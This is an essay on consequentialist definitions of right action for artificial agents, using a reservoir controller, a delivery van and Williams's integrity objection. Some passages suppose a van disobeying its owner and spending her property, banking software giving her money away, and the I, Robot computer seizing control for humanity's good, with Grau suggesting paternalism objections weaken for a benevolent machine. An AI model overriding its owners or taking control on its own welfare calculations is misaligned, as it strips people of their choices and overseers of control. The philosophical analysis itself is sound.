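# Consequentialist definitions of right action for an artificial agent that weighs outcomes for all sentient beings

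## What a consequentialist definition of rightness says

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form, classical utilitarianism, counts only the pleasure and pain of every being that can feel them. Opponents think other facts also matter in their own right, such as whether an act breaks a promise or violates somebody's rights. Both sides have mostly argued about human choices, but the definition does not refer to human beings, so one can ask what it would imply for a machine.

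Suppose a computer controls the gates of a reservoir during a storm. If it leaves both gates shut, water spills over the dam and floods forty homes. If it opens the north gate, the water covers a road and strands some drivers overnight in the cold. If it opens the south gate, the water drowns three hundred sheep. For a consequentialist, the right choice for the machine depends on how each option compares with the others in its effects, now and later, on the householders, the drivers, the sheep and anyone else the water affects.

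### A ranking and a rule

An *option* is an act that the agent could perform at the time of choice. Doing nothing counts as an option, so the controller has three. The *outcome* of an option is everything that would be the case if the agent took it, so far as this differs from one option to another. *Act consequentialism* is the view that an option is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. As a formula:

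> Option *a* is right if and only if V(outcome of *a*) ≥ V(outcome of *b*) for every available option *b*.

V stands for a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. If we use invented values of −100 for leaving both gates shut, −30 for opening the north gate and −50 for opening the south gate, then opening the north gate is right and the other two options are wrong. The negative values don't change this, because the formula compares the options only with one another. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made the same point in *Ethics* (1912). When he wrote that one act causes "more pleasure" than another, he included cases where both cause more pain than pleasure and the better one causes a smaller excess of pain.

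The definition uses ≥ rather than > to allow for ties. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, words the classical view with "greater than", which, read strictly, leaves no right option when two options tie for best. Moore required only that a right act cause at least as much pleasure as any alternative. If drowning the sheep also had a value of −30, the controller could rightly open either gate. It would have no duty to open the north gate in particular, since Moore reserved "duty" and "ought" for cases where one option is better than all the others.

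The formula has two separable parts, the ranking V and the rule that ties rightness to the top of the ranking, whatever that ranking is. Douglas Portmore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, points out that utilitarianism shares this rule with ethical egoism, the view that each agent ought to do what is best for itself. Egoists and utilitarians disagree only about V, so accepting the rule does not settle which gate the machine should open.

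The one restriction on V is that it must not use the word "right" or any equivalent. Suppose an engineer ranks the south-gate outcome low because drowning sheep is wrong. Her reasoning is circular, because she must already know which acts are wrong to compute V, and she wanted V to tell her that. She avoids the circularity if she ranks the outcome low because the sheep suffer as they drown. On Portmore's account, an act consequentialist may base the ranking on almost anything, including whether somebody broke a promise or treated a person as a mere means, but not on the rightness or wrongness of the acts themselves.

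The formula also assumes there is a fact about what would happen if the agent took each option. If there is no such fact because the outcome depends on chance, V has to rank probability distributions over outcomes instead.

### From Bentham to Moore

Jeremy Bentham published the first of the classic statements in 1789. He ranked outcomes by the intensity and duration of the pleasures and pains in them, and he accepted that a trivial game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. In 1861, John Stuart Mill ranked pleasures by quality as well as quantity, with people who had experienced both kinds as the judges. Henry Sidgwick, usually cited in the 1907 edition, treated pleasure as the only ultimate good but let a fairer distribution break ties. The slogan associated with these views, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading. If nine people each gain 1 unit of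 happiness and a tenth loses 20, most people are happier but the total falls by 11, so a classical utilitarian would reject the change unless every alternative were worse.

Moore denied that pleasure is the only good and counted other things as good too, above all love between persons and the enjoyment of beauty. He also changed his mind, between two books, about what sort of claim consequentialism makes, as Thomas Hurka describes in *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore treated consequentialism as true by definition, because he took "one ought to do this" to mean "this will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell objected the following year that people who assert "one ought to do what will produce the most good" plainly mean something that others can dispute. If Moore were correct, the sentence would mean only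 that what will produce the most good will produce the most good.

Moore gave way. In *Ethics* he looked instead for a characteristic that belongs to all right acts and to no others, "over and above the mere fact that they are right". A consequentialist "definition" of rightness, in this later sense, tells you which acts are right and leaves the meaning of the word alone. Someone who rejects it may be mistaken but isn't misusing English. (The theory that Moore set out so carefully in the book's opening chapter is the version based on pleasure alone. He thought it close to the truth in some respects and quite false in others.)

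### The claims inside classical utilitarianism

The classical theory looks like a single principle, but Sinnott-Armstrong's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into eleven claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Rightness depends only on consequences | The nature of the act, or anything that happened before it |
| Actual | The consequences that count are those that in fact follow | Intended, foreseen, foreseeable or likely ones |
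| Direct | They are the consequences of the act itself | Those of the agent's motive, or of a rule for acts of that kind |
| Evaluative | Only the value of the consequences matters | Their other features |
| Hedonism | That value depends only on pleasure and pain | Freedom, knowledge or life as goods in themselves |
| Maximizing | Only the best will do | The merely satisfactory, or any improvement on how things stand |
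| Aggregative | The value of the whole is a function of the values of its parts | Ranking whole worlds without such a function |
| Total | The sum of good minus bad decides | The average per person |
| Universal | Effects on all people or sentient beings count | Counting only the agent, one society or the present generation |
| Equal consideration | Similar benefits matter equally, whoever gets them | Extra weight for the worse off |
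| Agent-neutrality | The ranking is the same from the agent's standpoint as from an observer's | A ranking that shifts with the agent |

Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can reject one and keep the other. Moore, for example, rejected hedonism but kept maximizing. In *Principia* he held that a beautiful landscape has some value even with nobody there to see it, though he soon retreated from this view. A gate controller that followed the early Moore would count a flood's ruin of a beautiful valley as a reason against choosing the south gate, even if no one would ever visit the valley, whereas a hedonist controller would give the valley no weight.

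Prioritarians give more weight to benefits the worse off the recipient is, so they drop equal consideration, but they can keep the universal claim. David Cummiskey's entry on consequentialism in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) gives numbers that illustrate the difference. Two people's lives could be at levels 10 and 2, 5 and 5, or 4 and 8. The totals are 12, 10 and 12, so a classical utilitarian ranks 5 and 5 last and the other two equal first. If each person instead contributes the logarithm of their level, which is one simple way to give gains at the bottom more weight, 4 and 8 comes first, then 5 and 5, then 10 and 2. Both approaches count everybody and require the agent to bring about the best outcome, but they rank the outcomes differently.

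The universal claim is the one that includes the sheep. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sinnott-Armstrong's wording, "all people or sentient beings", allows a version that covers only humans. Moore, however, included every being, including animals, that can feel pleasure or pain and that the act affects at any time, and he was prepared to add disembodied spirits if there are any.

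### Which theories deserve the name

Philosophers agree that a theory must include the claim at the top of the table to be consequentialist, but they disagree about what else it needs, if anything. David McNaughton, Piers Rawling, Frances Howard-Snyder and Philip Pettit would also require agent-neutrality, which excludes egoism. Jonathan Bennett, John Broome and John Skorupski prefer the wider use. The wider use includes some absurd theories, such as the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, because they make rightness depend only on consequences. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts this because a bad consequentialist theory doesn't make the others any worse, and anyone who wants a narrower class can speak of "evaluative" or "agent-neutral" consequentialism.

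A more serious worry is that the wide definition may exclude nothing. In 1993 James Dreier described how to turn any moral theory into a consequentialist one by treating the features of acts that the theory considers relevant as part of the outcomes. Portmore later argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for every plausible rival to consequentialism. On one view, for example, an act is right when it accords with God's will, and God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version ranks every outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above every outcome in which the agent breaks one, and requires the agent to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. Murder and lying are still wrong, but the explanation no longer mentions God.

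Promises are harder to fit into a consequentialist theory. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep it. But if broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one, so an impartial ranking favours Abe's breaking his. A theorist who wants to rewrite the common view as consequentialist therefore lets the ranking vary with the agent, so that Abe's own breach ranks lowest for Abe but not for a bystander. This preserves the common verdict but gives up agent-neutrality. Dreier concludes from such rewriting that if every plausible theory has a consequentialist twin with the same verdicts, the two differ no more than 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and the label "consequentialist" is uninformative.

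Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that not every theory has such a twin. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice and for every agent, the right options are all and only the highest-ranked ones available. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if its verdicts satisfy three conditions. Agents who face the same set of outcomes must get the same verdicts. Every choice must contain at least one right option. And if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is not right in any choice where *x* is available.

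The last condition is the least obvious, and Brown illustrates it with a "satisficing" theory, on which an option is right if it yields at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best option would yield. Suppose the options yield totals of 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80 and both are right. A ranking would have to place 100 above 80 in the first choice and level with it in the second. No fixed ranking can do both, so the recipe fails for this theory. It also fails for a theory with absolute prohibitions that can conflict, since such a theory sometimes leaves an agent with no right option, and for Abe's theory, because it gives different verdicts to different agents.

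This dispute is partly about words. Rewriters who accept agent-relative rankings will reject Brown's demand for the same verdicts, and Brown doubts that "consequentialism" has one correct definition. The satisficing case raises a substantive problem, because accommodating it requires the value of an outcome to depend on what else was available. V in the formula above is then no longer a function of the outcome alone.

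S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks it matters more whether one *should* rewrite a theory than whether one can. The restriction on V is relevant here because the most mechanical version of the recipe ranks the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones, and so takes its ranking from the verdicts that the ranking was supposed to explain. W. D. Ross made a related complaint in 1939: if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking promises is wrong. Portmore replies that rewriting need not be so mechanical. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, which gives him a reason to prefer keeping them, and that reason can support the ranking without any appeal to wrongness. Seth Lazar defends rewriting on practical grounds and doesn't claim that it explains anything. Once a theory's verdicts for cases of full information are expressed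 as a ranking, decision theory can extend them to cases of uncertainty, which would be of some use to anyone programming a gate controller.

The charge of emptiness is much weaker against a definition that also specifies V. A definition that ranks outcomes by the welfare of all sentient beings, with equal weight for equal interests and the same ranking for every agent, contradicts common opinion because it requires Abe to break his promise whenever doing so leaves those beings even slightly better off.

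### Applying the definition to a machine

An *artificial agent* is a machine that uses information about its surroundings to select among options. The gate controller is one if it reads the water levels and selects an option based on them. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat.

Applying the formula to such a machine requires a list of its options, the outcome of each and the ranking V. None of these refers to what goes on inside the machine. Listing the options may seem difficult, since a program that runs as written could not, in one sense, have done anything else. Moore met the same difficulty with people. He counted an act as open to an agent if the agent would have done it had they chosen to, and he left undecided whether they could have chosen to. He also thought that we never willed a great many of the acts we could have avoided in this sense. For the controller,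 the corresponding test is whether the south gate would have opened if the selection step had returned "south". This extends Moore's test, which concerned acts under the control of our wills, but keeps its structure.

Responsibility is harder to set aside. Brown restricts his agents to creatures whose actions are apt for moral evaluation, and someone might say that a sluice controller is no more apt for it than the storm. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether wrongness implies blame. Cummiskey thinks it does, and on his view it would be odd to call the machine's selection wrong unless the machine could answer for it. Other utilitarians accept blameless wrongdoing, and the formula supports them at least to the extent that it doesn't include blame. A reader who agrees with Cummiskey can take "the right option" to mean the option that it would be best for the machine to select.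 The comparison of outcomes stays the same, and the people who built the controller, who can answer for what they do, still have reason to care about the result.

If the controller were sentient and one of the options would hurt it, its pain would be part of that option's outcome, and V would have to include that pain alongside the drivers' cold night and the drowning of the sheep.

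## What the definition demands of an agent

Suppose a baker owns a self-driving delivery van. On a winter evening, while carrying a load of cakes, the van comes upon a cyclist at the roadside with a broken ankle and no phone signal. The van can drive on and finish its round, take him to a hospital an hour away, which will leave the cakes spoiled, or go back to the last village and bring a nurse, who will lose her evening. The table shows how each option turns out for each person, using invented numbers.

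| Option | Cyclist | Baker | Customers | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Take him to the hospital | −10 | −12 | −3 | 0 | −25 |
| Fetch the nurse | −20 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −25 |

By the act-consequentialist formula, the van may take the cyclist to the hospital or fetch the nurse, and driving on is wrong.

If the nurse lived a little further away and the total for fetching her fell to −26, fetching her would be wrong, even though it would still spare the cyclist most of a night in the cold. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross, 2006) points out that such a definition counts an act that falls just short of the standard as wrong, the same as one that falls far short.

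Driving on is an option like the other two, and its outcome includes the cyclist's night in the cold, even though the van did not injure him. Bernard Williams calls the underlying idea *negative responsibility* in his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. An agent who voluntarily refrains from an act, knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome than doing it, is responsible for the worse outcome. The formula itself is about rightness and does not mention knowledge or responsibility. Many critics reply that doing harm is morally different from letting it happen. Williams, also a critic, thinks the difference matters a great deal but doubts that it is clear enough to settle hard cases. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a van that drives past an injured man is doing something or failing to do something.

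The definition demands impartiality because of how it ranks outcomes. If everyone's losses count equally, the van must not give extra weight to its own losses, or to the baker's because she owns it. Doubling the weight of the baker's losses would bring the hospital trip to −37 and fetching the nurse to −27, so only fetching the nurse would be right. If her losses had twenty times the weight of anyone else's, fetching the nurse would come to −63 and the van would drive on.

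When two options tie, either is right, so the baker could have the van break ties in her favour. It would then fetch the nurse and save most of the cakes. She would gain little from this in practice, because exact ties between real outcomes must be rare.

### What counts as a consequence

The table stops at the end of the evening, but consequentialists have traditionally counted everything that would not have happened without the act. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man who gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on them reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and in her anger she stabs and kills him. She wouldn't have killed him if the present had been spoons, so on the traditional count his death is a consequence of the gift.

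Most people, and the law, would say that the wife caused the death and the giver did not. One explanation is that a later voluntary act breaks the causal chain. A coincidence can break it too: if she had tripped and fallen on the knives, the gift would still not have been the cause of her death. A consequentialist could accept this and count only *proximate* consequences, those that occur without an intervening coincidence or voluntary act by someone else. Agents and observers could then judge rightness much more easily, since they could ignore most of the distant future.

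Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the proximate view worth considering but knows of nobody who has developed it. It has the awkward result that the cyclist's relief would not count in favour of the van fetching the nurse, because her choice to come stands between the van's trip and his relief. Many machines only pass information to people who then decide what to do. On the proximate view, hardly anything that followed would count as a consequence of what such a machine did.

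Another question is whether the outcome of an act includes the act itself. Williams holds that my own act is not part of its outcome, although somebody else's act can be. In his best-known example, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams says the outcome of Jim's refusal is that *Pedro kills* twenty people, not merely that twenty people die.

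If an outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent took the option, then Jim's act of shooting is part of the outcome too. Including it would make a large difference to a ranking that treated killing as bad in itself, but it makes almost no difference to a ranking based on how sentient beings fare, because there the killing affects the total only through the death, fear and grief it involves.

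### What counts as an option

Comparing outcomes requires knowing which options the agent has, and this is hard to settle when the result depends on what the agent will do later. Holly Smith devised the standard case in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the dispute that followed. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed to, she would never write them.

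*Possibilists* think she ought to agree. They hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she could perform over the rest of her life, and agreeing is the first step in that series. *Actualists* think she ought to decline, because they compare what would actually happen under each choice.

Possibilists have to accept that Procrastinate ought to agree, even though agreeing will lead to the worst of the three results, however terrible we make it. They reply that she ought to agree and write the comments, and that *given* that she won't write them, she ought to decline. They can also explain why a friend who knew her habits would tell her to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, one should not tell him to turn right, even though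 he ought to.

Actualists have the opposite problem, which is that their view excuses people from duties because they are disposed to behave badly. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, in which case he will kill nobody tomorrow. Although he could refrain from killing anyone on either day, actualists have to say he ought to kill one person today.

The actualists Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter argue that what someone ought to do depends on which set of options we consider. If we consider both steps together, Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments. If we consider only her reply to the student, she ought to decline. She can't do both, so Jackson and Pargetter have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

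*Securitists* ask what the agent can make sure of now. If Procrastinate could form an intention today that would lead her to finish the comments, then agreeing and writing them is an option for her, and her habits are no excuse. If no intention she could form today would get the comments written, it isn't an option, and she ought to decline. All these views, as philosophers usually state them, assume that there is a fact about what she would do. *Probabilism* offers another answer for people who think that free choice requires an open future, and that there may therefore be no such fact.

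The same problem can arise in a program. Suppose the van's scheduling software would turn it round halfway to the hospital to make the next delivery, leaving the cyclist further from help, for a total of −70. A possibilist would still let the van set out, because the completed trip ties for best. An actualist would have it fetch the nurse. A securitist would ask whether the step that selects "hospital" can also switch off the scheduler. The securitist's approach seems the most useful for machines. It extends the test for the reservoir gates, which was whether a gate would open if the selection step returned its name, and an engineer can run that test more easily on software than on a person.

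### The demandingness objection

Sinnott-Armstrong gives an example of a demand that seems excessive. Someone whose old shoes are dirty but serviceable could spend $100 on a new pair, or give the money to a charity that would use it to save a life.

1. If the definition is true, an act is wrong whenever the agent could have done something with a better outcome.
2. Giving the $100 to the charity would have a better outcome than buying the shoes.
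3. So if the definition is true, buying the shoes is wrong.
4. But buying the shoes is not wrong.
5. So the definition is false.

The same argument applies to watching television, and to teaching philosophy when one could work for a relief agency. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics describes the worry that maximizing seems to leave little room for personal projects, amusements or relationships. Norcross distinguishes this from the complaint of someone who finds mountain climbing too demanding and takes up reading about it instead. The critics claim that morality does not require so much, not just that they are unwilling to do it. They also claim that people sometimes do more than their duty, as when a doctor risks his life to treat an epidemic in a remote village. This would be impossible if the doctor's duty were to do the best he can.

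Some consequentialists, among them Shelly Kagan and Peter Singer, accept the demand and reject premise 4. Norcross considers this a respectable reply. He notes that "common sense" once gave women a lower moral status than men, and that philosophers as good as Aristotle and Hume held such views. This history shows that a widespread moral conviction can be mistaken, but it doesn't show that this one is. Richard Chappell, in *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), doubts that the objection is more than a complaint. Parting with the money may be hard on us, he argues, but going without treatment is far harder on a child with intestinal parasites. He is right that the word "demanding" draws attention to the giver's burden and away from the child's. But a critic can grant this and still deny that buying the shoes is wrong.

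Chappell's second reply addresses that denial by separating what we have most reason to do from what minimal decency requires. Someone who buys the shoes falls short of the best without being a monster. Mill drew a similar line when he reserved "wrong" for failures that make the agent liable to punishment. But his distinction gives odd results if liability depends on whether punishment would be useful. Norcross imagines two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, with the same intention and the same consequences. If punishing only one of them would do any good, then only that person acted wrongly.

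A *satisficing* consequentialist requires only an outcome that is good enough, and so denies that premise 1 is true of all consequentialist definitions. What counts as enough can depend on how much the agent would have to sacrifice. The doctor may stay at home if going would risk his life, but he must help if all the villagers need is a box of tablets. A *progressive* consequentialist requires only that the agent make the world better than it would be if the agent did nothing. Either version would let people buy some new shoes.

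Norcross objects that any such threshold gives weight to the wrong differences. Suppose that Smith and Jones each do wrong if they give less than $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Smith's choice determines whether he does wrong, while Jones does wrong either way, but a dollar more is at stake in Jones's choice. A utilitarian who had time to persuade only one of them would have no reason to choose Smith.

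### Giving up right and wrong

Norcross thinks the same argument counts against maximizing, which puts the threshold at the top. In a race, we make a lot of the difference between first and second, but we also give medals to the top three, and he regards both lines as conventions. His own view, *scalar consequentialism*, ranks the available acts by the goodness of their outcomes and includes how far apart they are, without classing any of them as right, wrong or obligatory. On this view, it would be best for the doctor to go to the village, and there is no further question about whether he must. In *Morality by degrees* (2020), Norcross allows that words like "right" may still be useful in practice, since many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength.

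Norcross answers the worry that a theory without duties cannot guide anyone by arguing that reasons can guide us by degrees. If I judge that cauliflower is better for me than pizza, how strongly that judgment influences me will depend on how much better I think it is. Lawlor (2009) accepts that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent but thinks that dropping "ought" gives up more than Norcross admits. Lawlor also argues that cases like Smith's and Jones's show only that a consequentialist doesn't *care* about permissibility, and that there is nothing wrong with deriving an all-or-nothing property from one that comes in degrees. The second point seems correct, since height comes in degrees and yet there can be exactly one tallest person in a room. *Degrees and Demands* defends a compromise on which morality makes demands, but sometimes in degrees.

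Anyone who adopts the scalar view gives up the definition of right action and keeps only the ranking. This would not change the van's behavior, because software that always selects an option from the top of the ranking will fetch the nurse or go to the hospital, whatever we call the lower-ranked options. The sizes of the gaps between options could matter more to the engineers. If they have time to fix only one of two equally common faults, they should fix the one that makes the van drive past injured people, which loses 35 units each time, rather than the one that makes it pick an option worth −26 over one worth −25. The maximizing definition classes both choices as wrong without distinguishing between them, although its ranking contains the information needed to do so.

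### The integrity objection

Williams's main objection would remain even if the demands were light. Besides Jim, he describes George, who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a rival will take it and push the work in more dangerous directions. Williams thinks a utilitarian would say that Jim should shoot and George should take the job. He wonders whether the answer about George could be right at all, and whether the answer about Jim, even if right, is *obviously* right. One can set out the argument in steps, drawing partly on Hojjat's *Utilitarianism and Integrity an Assessment of William's Critique of Utilitarianism*.

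1. Consequentialism is concerned with which states of affairs the world contains, so it makes agents responsible for what they fail to prevent as well as for what they do.
2. So other people's projects can determine what an agent ought to do, even when this conflicts with the projects and attitudes that the agent most closely identifies with.
3. An agent who must set those projects aside whenever the total requires it becomes alienated from their own actions, and so loses their integrity.
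4. A correct account of right action would not require this.
5. So consequentialism is not a correct account of right action.

A utilitarian might try to soften the second step by counting George's distress among the harms of taking the job. Williams thinks this achieves little. If taking the job is best before anyone counts the distress, then George's feeling that he has done wrong is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and it is in any case only one man's feeling. To show why a utilitarian should hesitate to count such feelings at all, Williams describes a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small, harmless racial minority very disagreeable. If feelings that rest on a mistake count in full, the total may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian who discounts the majority's discomfort because it rests on a mistake should discount George's distress as well.

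Defenders of consequentialism tend to resist the fourth step. They can say that, with so many lives at stake, Jim's refusal would be squeamish self-indulgence. Williams admits that this charge is powerful but denies that it is a new argument. He argues that it asks Jim to treat his sense that the shooting is wrong as just an unpleasant experience, which only someone who already accepts utilitarianism would do. This is a fair reply to the charge, but it doesn't show that Jim's sense of wrongness is accurate, and relatives could truthfully tell him that he might have prevented the captives' deaths.

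### An agent with no projects of its own

Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, finds the integrity objection powerful for humans but doubts that it has much weight for machines. The people who build a robot largely determine whether it has commitments that could conflict with impartial morality. Grau even suggests that it may be wrong to create a moral robot and burden it with projects that it would constantly have to subordinate to the total good. On this view, designers have a reason not to give a robot the kind of self that could ask "is my life meaningful?"

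If the van has no such self, the third step of Williams's argument fails, because the van has no projects for the total to alienate it from. The first two steps still hold, because the van is answerable, in whatever sense a machine can be, for the cyclist it drives past, and other people's projects determine what it should do.

The demandingness objection changes in a similar way. Premise 4 seems plausible because we think people may keep something for themselves, but the van needs nothing for itself. Satisficing loses much of its appeal for the same reason. A threshold below the best made sense because the best option could require the doctor to give up his life, but when the agent gives up nothing, it is hard to see why it should accept −26 when −25 is available.

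The definition still requires sacrifices, though. Williams observes that the utilitarian project of bringing about the best outcome would be vacuous if nobody had more basic projects, since there would be little for it to promote. If the machine has no such projects, the ones at stake all belong to others, and in the van's case largely to the baker. If the van takes the cyclist to the hospital, it uses the baker's vehicle, spoils her cakes and disobeys her instruction to finish the round. She might not mind for the sake of an injured man, but the definition applies to every choice the van makes, and there may often be something more useful for it to do than deliver cakes. Exhaustion would limit how much a person who tried to live this way could do, whereas the van needs only charging and repairs, which the baker pays for.

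So the objection about the shoes still applies, but the owner makes the sacrifice instead of the software. Most people think the baker may spend $100 on shoes. If the software that manages her bank account gives the money to a charity instead, she loses the choice that critics of the definition wanted to protect. A satisficer could set the threshold according to the *owner's* sacrifice. That would restore some of her freedom, but Norcross's argument about arbitrary thresholds would also apply to this one.

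Grau discusses a much larger case, from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A central computer concludes that humans will destroy themselves and takes control to prevent it, reasoning that some people must lose their lives and freedoms for humanity to survive. Nothing in the film suggests that the computer has miscalculated, yet viewers are meant to side with the people who resist. Grau thinks complaints about paternalism are justified here. He adds that much of what offends us about paternalism is that the people who practise it often don't have our best interests in mind, and that this objection would not apply to a machine that did.

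A consequentialist can say that the ranking already includes whatever the owner loses. The table includes the baker's 12 units, and a fuller table would also include her anger, her lost customers and the injured people nobody helps once bakers stop buying such vans. But her ownership of the cakes and her instruction to the van to deliver them would change the total only through effects like these.

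## Whether intended effects bear on rightness

Suppose damp grain in a large store is heating up and will catch fire before morning unless somebody cools it, and the fire will spread to the houses next door. The night manager can cool the grain by starting the ventilation fans. She starts them, although she knows the blades will kill the bats roosting in the fan duct and she has no time to get them out.

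An *intended effect* is one the agent aims at, as her goal or as a means to it. If the manager wants to save the houses, she intends their survival as her goal and the cooling of the grain as the means. A *foreseen effect* is one the agent expects, whether or not she aims at it. The manager foresees the bats' deaths but doesn't intend them, and she would be relieved to find the duct empty. Her *motive* is the desire or concern that moves her to act. Two managers could intend to save the houses, one because she cares about the neighbours and the other because she wants her bonus.

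A third manager hates bats. She knows that the fans will save the houses but doesn't care, and she starts them to kill the bats. She intends the deaths and merely foresees that the houses will survive. Once she presses the switch, everything happens as it would have if either of the other managers had pressed it.

An act consequentialist has to give all three managers the same verdict. The general claim is:

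If two agents have the same options, and each option would have the same outcome whichever of them took it, then the same options are right for both, whatever they intend.

This follows from the formula because V ranks only outcomes. For two outcomes to be the same, the agents' own feelings must also be the same. If the third manager enjoys killing the bats, a hedonist must count her pleasure as a small point in favour of starting the fans.

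To judge the act separately from the agent, we need a version of the story in which the fans do harm. Suppose the grain is already smouldering deep inside the heap. The fans then feed air to the fire, which would have gone out if the manager had left the store sealed.

| Why she starts the fans | Grain only hot: starting the fans has the best outcome | Grain smouldering: starting the fans has a worse outcome |
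|---|---|---|
| To save the houses | Act right; agent deserves credit | Act wrong; agent deserves little or no blame if she could not have known |
| To kill the bats | Act right; agent deserves blame | Act wrong; agent deserves blame |

The verdict on the act changes only between columns. The top right cell assumes the actual-value view. Whether an unforeseeable result can make an act wrong is a separate dispute. On the expected-value view, the columns would describe what the evidence supports, but the verdict would still be the same in both rows.

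### Moore on motives

Moore defends this separation in chapter V of *Ethics*. Some of his opponents thought an act is right only if it comes from a good motive. Others went further and thought a good motive is enough, whatever the consequences. Moore agrees that we judge people by their motives, and even that morality advanced when people began to do so, but he denies that these judgments are about rightness. He points out that we often say somebody acted wrongly from the best of motives, and that we still call the act wrong even though the motive partly excuses the person.

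He suggests that people who tie rightness to motives have confused it with something else. They may think that some motives are good or bad in themselves. If so, the whole situation is better when the manager acts from concern for her neighbours than from spite, but the consequences of starting the fans are the same. Or they may be thinking of the acts a motive tends to produce. Spite led to a right act tonight, but it usually leads to wrong ones, so we have reason to disapprove of it.

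Moore thinks that people also often confuse wrongness with blameworthiness. On his account, to say that someone deserves blame means that it would be right to blame them. Blaming is a further act with its own consequences, and it may stop the person from doing similar things in future. We therefore have more reason to blame someone whose motive is likely to lead them wrong again. Moore accepts the odd result that a person can deserve the strongest condemnation for an act that was right.

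Moore's claim about how people ordinarily judge is open to doubt. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) cites experiments from 2008 in which Fiery Cushman found that people's judgments of how *wrong* an act is depend largely on the agent's state of mind, while their judgments about *punishment* also depend on what the agent caused. This is nearly the reverse of Moore's division. He can still recommend his way of using the words, but he can't assume that most people already follow it.

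C. D. Broad, in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* (1914), objects to Moore's setting motives aside. He argues that if a motive can be good in itself, it affects how good the world is, and that Moore excludes it only because it comes before the act. Broad considers it arbitrary to count only what comes after the act. An act with the best consequences can still leave the universe as a whole worse than another act would have. He proposes instead that an act is objectively right if the total value of the universe, past, present and future, is at least as great as it would have been with any alternative.

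On Broad's definition, a good enough motive can make up for bad effects. He thinks William Pitt may have acted rightly when he borrowed to pay for the early stages of the war against revolutionary France, because his motives were good even though the results were quite bad. The inquisitor Torquemada also had good motives, but the effects of his actions were so terrible that he almost certainly acted wrongly.

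This is a fair objection to any consequentialist who counts motives as good in themselves. It does not apply if V ranks outcomes only by the welfare of sentient beings, because a motive then has value only through what it leads somebody to feel or do.

Broad also noticed a distinction in ordinary speech that helps to explain the disagreement. People may say that Torquemada's acts were wrong but that it was right *of him* to do them, since he sincerely believed they were right. The second remark is about his conscientiousness rather than his motives in general, as another of Broad's examples shows. One parent spoils his children because he likes to see them happy, and another because he conscientiously believes that pleasure is the only good. We prefer the first parent's motive, but Broad thinks we would say that only the second was right to do it.

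Moore's chapter is about motives, and his argument may not carry over to intentions. His alternatives do have counterparts, since the intention to kill bats might be bad in itself, tend to produce wrong acts, or give us a reason to blame. But intentions are more closely tied than motives to what people do. The manager who wants her bonus can act tonight exactly as the one who loves her neighbours would. But if the bats fly out before the manager who hates them reaches the switch, she will leave the fans off and the houses will burn.

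### Bentham and Mill on intention

In a chapter on intentionality in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped lead the person to act. He called it *obliquely* intentional if the person expected it but was not moved to act by that prospect. His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow while they were hunting. The death was directly intentional if Tyrrel meant to kill the king, and obliquely intentional if he aimed at a stag while realising that he could hit the king instead. In Bentham's terms, the bats' deaths were intentional for all three managers.

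Bentham counted only pleasure and pain as good or bad in themselves, so he thought calling an intention "good" was a loose way of describing the consequences the person had in view, or the motive. But he also argued that intentions affect how much harm an act does. When people hear of a deliberate injury, they have reason to fear that the same person, or others, will do it again. An accident causes much less alarm. This alarm is an effect of the act, so it belongs in V.

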